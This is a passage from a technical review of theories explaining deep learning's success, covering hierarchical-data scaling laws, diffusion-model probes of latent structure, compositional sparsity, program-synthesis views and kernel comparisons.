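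| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | Growth in training text that halves the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | About 40 times |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | About 140 times |

On TinyStories, for example, ten times as much text lets the model use a context about 3.7 times as long, which reduces the loss above the floor by about 35%.

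They then trained transformers in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA from scratch on different amounts of text. The loss fell at about the predicted rate on both collections. On WikiText, the fitted slopes agreed with the prediction, within the margin of error, however many of the eight data points they included. On TinyStories, they agreed for fits to as many as ten of the first twelve points. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length should depend on the amount of text. After rescaling by the measured exponents, the curves for different context lengths approximately overlapped.

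This is an impressive match for a formula with no adjustable parameters, but it is only indirect evidence for hierarchy, because no tree appears in the formula. Artificial grammars produce power laws like these, but other kinds of data might too. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. With further assumptions, Zipf's law leads to a power law for entropy much like the one for H_n. Cagnetta and colleagues consider that construction highly stylised and doubt that it captures long-range dependencies well.

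The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within the distance n\*. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss approached its limit faster than the overall scaling law. They expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, which would need far too much data as the context grew. A theorem about training would have to prove that gradient descent on a deep transformer learns this quickly, which the theory assumes but does not explain.

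There are two smaller limitations. The estimates of γ come from the losses of trained models, because counting every possible context would take far too much text. Several architectures, including one that isn't a neural network, gave consistent values, so γ seems to be a property of the text. The experiments also cover distances of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while current models can take in more than 100,000 tokens at once.

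### Looking for hidden levels with diffusion models

A more direct test uses diffusion models, which generate text or images by removing noise step by step. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues partly corrupted a text or an image, had a diffusion model restore it, and recorded which parts had changed.

If the data come from a tree of hidden symbols, the changes should occur in blocks. With a little noise, the model may replace a few scattered words. With more, it can no longer infer some hidden symbol higher up the tree, so it generates a new one and rewrites everything below it. Sclocchi and colleagues calculated that in the random hierarchy model, the blocks are largest at the noise level where the model first becomes unable to infer the label at the top of the tree, and get smaller beyond it. In a simulation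 with nine levels and 512 symbols, the blocks were largest when about 30% of the symbols were masked.

They found a similar peak in real data. For text, they took 300 passages of 128 tokens from WikiText2, hid varying fractions of the tokens, and had the model fill them in 50 times for each fraction. Changes were correlated over the longest distance, seven or eight tokens, when about 60% of the tokens were hidden. For images, they used 344 ImageNet photographs, restored each one 128 times, and divided every photograph into 49 patches. The peak came 60% to 70% of the way through the noising process, which is also where the restored image tended to change class.

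As a control, they repeated the calculation for random fields that have long-range correlations but no hidden levels. The blocks in these fields kept growing until the noise had erased everything, so long-range correlations alone do not produce a peak at intermediate noise levels. This result rules out one alternative explanation, but other kinds of structure could still produce a peak. The test also depends on trained networks, since the diffusion model restores the data and, for images, a second network, CLIP, measures how much each patch has changed.

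*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, added noise to ImageNet images and restored them with a diffusion model, averaging the results over 100,000 samples. Past a certain noise level, the restored image usually belonged to a different class but kept some of the original's low-level features. A hierarchical model predicts this, because new high-level symbols can reuse old low-level parts.

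These experiments make it more likely that text and images have hidden levels. But a hierarchy can still be unlearnable, as with grammars in which no single patch correlates with the label. The more relevant evidence about training is therefore that correlations in text are strong enough to detect at short distances and fade gradually at longer ones. The diffusion experiments do not address whether the parts of a photograph correlate with its label in the way the theorems require.

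### Compositional sparsity

Tomaso Poggio and colleagues start from the functions that computers can calculate. In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if it is a composition of polynomially many smaller functions, each with at most a fixed number of inputs. They proved that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this property. Each step reads and changes only a few symbols, so a small group of logic gates can carry it out, and linking these groups gives the whole function.

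*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists GPT-5 as a co-author, gives a version in which no gate needs more than three inputs. Replacing each gate with a few neurons turns the circuit into a deep network of polynomial size. Real-valued inputs and outputs first have to be rounded to a fixed number of binary digits.

A deep network can need far fewer parameters than a shallow one to represent a hierarchical function. Danhofer and colleagues quote a theorem for targets with d inputs that are built from functions of a few variables. To reach error ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network whose connections follow the target's structure needs about d·ε^(−2). With 20 inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10^20 parameters for the shallow network and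 2,000 for the deep one.

They conclude that this property drives the success of deep networks, because almost any task of practical interest must be efficiently computable. But pseudorandom functions also have this property, and no efficient algorithm can learn them if standard cryptography is secure. The property therefore can't explain why some functions are learnable. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that it is necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning.

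One of Poggio's own examples of a hierarchical function is the product of eight inputs, computed by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, until one number remains. When every input is +1 or −1, this product is a parity, the standard example of a function that is easy to represent but hard for gradient descent to learn.

Poggio also suggests that compositional sparsity helps optimization by reducing an exponentially large search to a polynomial one. That can't be true of every efficiently computable function if the cryptographic assumptions hold. The paper's theorem about learning is weaker than this suggestion because it assumes that the training data include the output of every gate.

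Danhofer and colleagues note that a network can learn any efficiently computable function if it gets a separate training set for each of the function's simple parts. They suggest that ordinary text often provides these training sets, because people write down intermediate steps as well as conclusions. Their argument is close to Daniely's and has the same gap, since nobody has measured how many of the necessary steps people write down.

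They also cite Lindsey and others' 2025 study of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". This is evidence that trained networks compute in steps, but it doesn't show how the networks learned those steps.

Danhofer and colleagues apply the theory to convolutional networks, and attribute their success to each neuron taking input from only a small patch, rather than to the use of the same weights in every position. Work on the random hierarchy model suggests that shared weights matter too. The proof for that model relies on them, and Cagnetta and colleagues report that sharing weights can give convolutional networks an advantage over transformers on simple hierarchical data.

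### Deep learning as a search for programs

A related idea, popular among researchers who study the inside of trained networks, is that gradient descent searches for simple programs that explain the data. Furman sets it out in *deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026. Solomonoff induction is the ideal version of this search. It considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the shortest, but no computer can carry it out. Furman hypothesises that deep learning does something similar that is feasible in practice.

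The clearest example is a small transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. The network trains on perhaps 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorises these but does no better than chance on the rest. If training continues long enough, its accuracy on the other pairs rises abruptly to almost 100%.

When researchers examined the weights, they found that the network had learned a method. It places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and combines the angles using trigonometric identities. It then scores each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

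cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for several whole numbers k. For the correct answer every cosine is 1, while for wrong answers the terms tend to cancel. This structure appeared in the weights at about the time the network began to answer new questions correctly.

Furman's other main example is InceptionV1, an older network for classifying photographs. In one of its later layers, a neuron that responds to cars takes its input from neurons that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. Those neurons depend on detectors for simpler shapes. Many categories share the same low-level detectors.

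Both examples count against a strong version of Daniely's argument, because the networks learned their intermediate steps from final answers alone. Nobody gave the first network any trigonometry, and the labels for InceptionV1 were categories such as "dog" or "coffee mug", not edges or curves.

Furman calls the idea a hypothesis. The examples show that networks can learn such programs, but not that they usually do, and researchers are more likely to report a network whose mechanism they understood. A preference for simple programs also can't be the full explanation. A very short program can compute the parity of 50 inputs out of 100, but ordinary gradient descent doesn't find it. To explain the success of deep learning, the hypothesis would have to specify which simple programs gradient descent can find, which is the same question researchers try to answer with theorems about training.

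### How far fixed features go

Much of what networks learn might not need a hierarchy. One reason is a theorem that if an efficient statistical query learner can learn a family of targets, then some fixed features do slightly better than guessing on that family. Kernel methods have also reached close to 90% accuracy on the real images in CIFAR-10.

Trained networks still make fewer mistakes than kernel methods. In Allen-Zhu and Li's 2020 comparison, the best kernel method made three times as many mistakes as the network on CIFAR-10 and about 1.7 times as many on CIFAR-100. In the 2019 figures, the ratio on CIFAR-10 was between four and six.

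These are old results on small photographs, and the comparison depends on the type of network. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes a large 2020 study in which neural tangent kernels often did better than finite-width networks but usually did worse than conventional convolutional networks. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) notes that the kernel of an infinitely wide network can perform quite poorly compared with a finite network, and attributes this to the kernel's fixed features.

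Experiments by Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, suggest that the linear theory often doesn't describe how real networks train, whether or not it underestimates their accuracy. When they added a layer to a network and made the corresponding change to the tangent kernel, the network's prediction error did not change in the same way as the kernel's. A kernel that ignores training altogether had errors very close to those of the tangent kernel.

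The newest comparison, *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026), uses materials rather than images. It compares three ways of predicting a material's critical temperature: a neural network, a tangent kernel computed from the network's random starting weights, and a tangent kernel computed from its weights after training. The results below are in kelvin, for the two error measures available for all three.

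| Method | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 2.11 | 7.20 |
| Kernel from the trained weights | 2.24 | 7.61 |
| Kernel from the starting weights | 21.7 | 31.9 |

The kernel from the starting weights had errors four to ten times as large as the network's, so most of the useful features came from training. The success of the kernel from the trained weights is less surprising, because in a network with an ordinary output layer, that kernel's features include the outputs of the last hidden layer. The network's prediction is a weighted sum of those outputs, so the trained kernel could reproduce it almost by construction.

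Fixed features may better explain why gradient descent reaches a low training error. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe a common hypothesis that when a network has more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and some of them probably lie close to any random starting point, so gradient descent can reach one without moving the weights far. They stress that this is mostly conjecture outside the linear regime. The hypothesis also explains little about test error, because many of the settings that fit the training data may do badly on new inputs.

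Real tasks could also be simple because their data have few degrees of freedom. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images occupy only a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images. A network that could find coordinates on that surface would have a much smaller problem to solve. Danhofer and colleagues reply that real data often deviate from the smooth surfaces this theory assumes, and that it is not known whether a network can find such coordinates efficiently. This explanation is compatible with hierarchy, since finding the coordinates could take several layers.

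### Theorem and practice

In 2019, Yehudai and Shamir wrote that the field was "still quite far from a satisfying general explanation" for the success of neural networks. At the time, most proofs of successful training covered only what random features could learn. Such proofs now also cover several families of deep targets that fixed features cannot, or apparently cannot, learn efficiently. Practice has advanced much faster, and as of December 2026, language models write working software and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

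The table compares the conditions in the main theorems about deep targets with the way companies typically train a language model.

| Target | Order of training | Inputs | Algorithm | What the designer must know | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked quadratics | Layers join in turn, then train together | Gaussian, or certain mixtures | SGD with several additions | Pattern of skip links, approximate strength of each layer | Residual, with squaring neurons |
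| Random hierarchy model | One layer at a time | Strings from an artificial grammar | Gradient descent on a regression for each layer | Number of symbols per patch | Convolutional |
| Label hierarchies | One layer at a time | Any, with every label supplied | SGD with an unusual loss | Number of levels and complexity of each step | Residual |
| Chains of lookups | In stages, or all together on mixed lengths | Random artificial tables | A few gradient steps | Correct pattern for the value matrices | Transformer |
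| Ordinary text | All layers together | Natural | Adam or similar, on small batches | Very little about the structure of the text | Transformer |

The restriction to training one layer at a time probably reflects what is easier to prove, since joint training worked in experiments on the random hierarchy model. But on CIFAR-100, freezing each layer before training the next lowered accuracy by several percentage points, so a theory of layerwise training would leave out part of what makes real networks accurate.

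Prior knowledge of the structure is harder to dismiss. A transformer trained on ordinary text has to learn from the text which words belong together. Transformers have learned this for small artificial grammars, but this has only been shown in experiments, not proved.

Small changes to the algorithm can also have large effects. Danhofer and colleagues point to the common assumption that SGD uses each example only once, which greatly increases the number of examples needed to learn some targets. Most proofs leave out Adam, momentum and repeated passes over the data, which are standard in practice, and any of them could make a similar difference.
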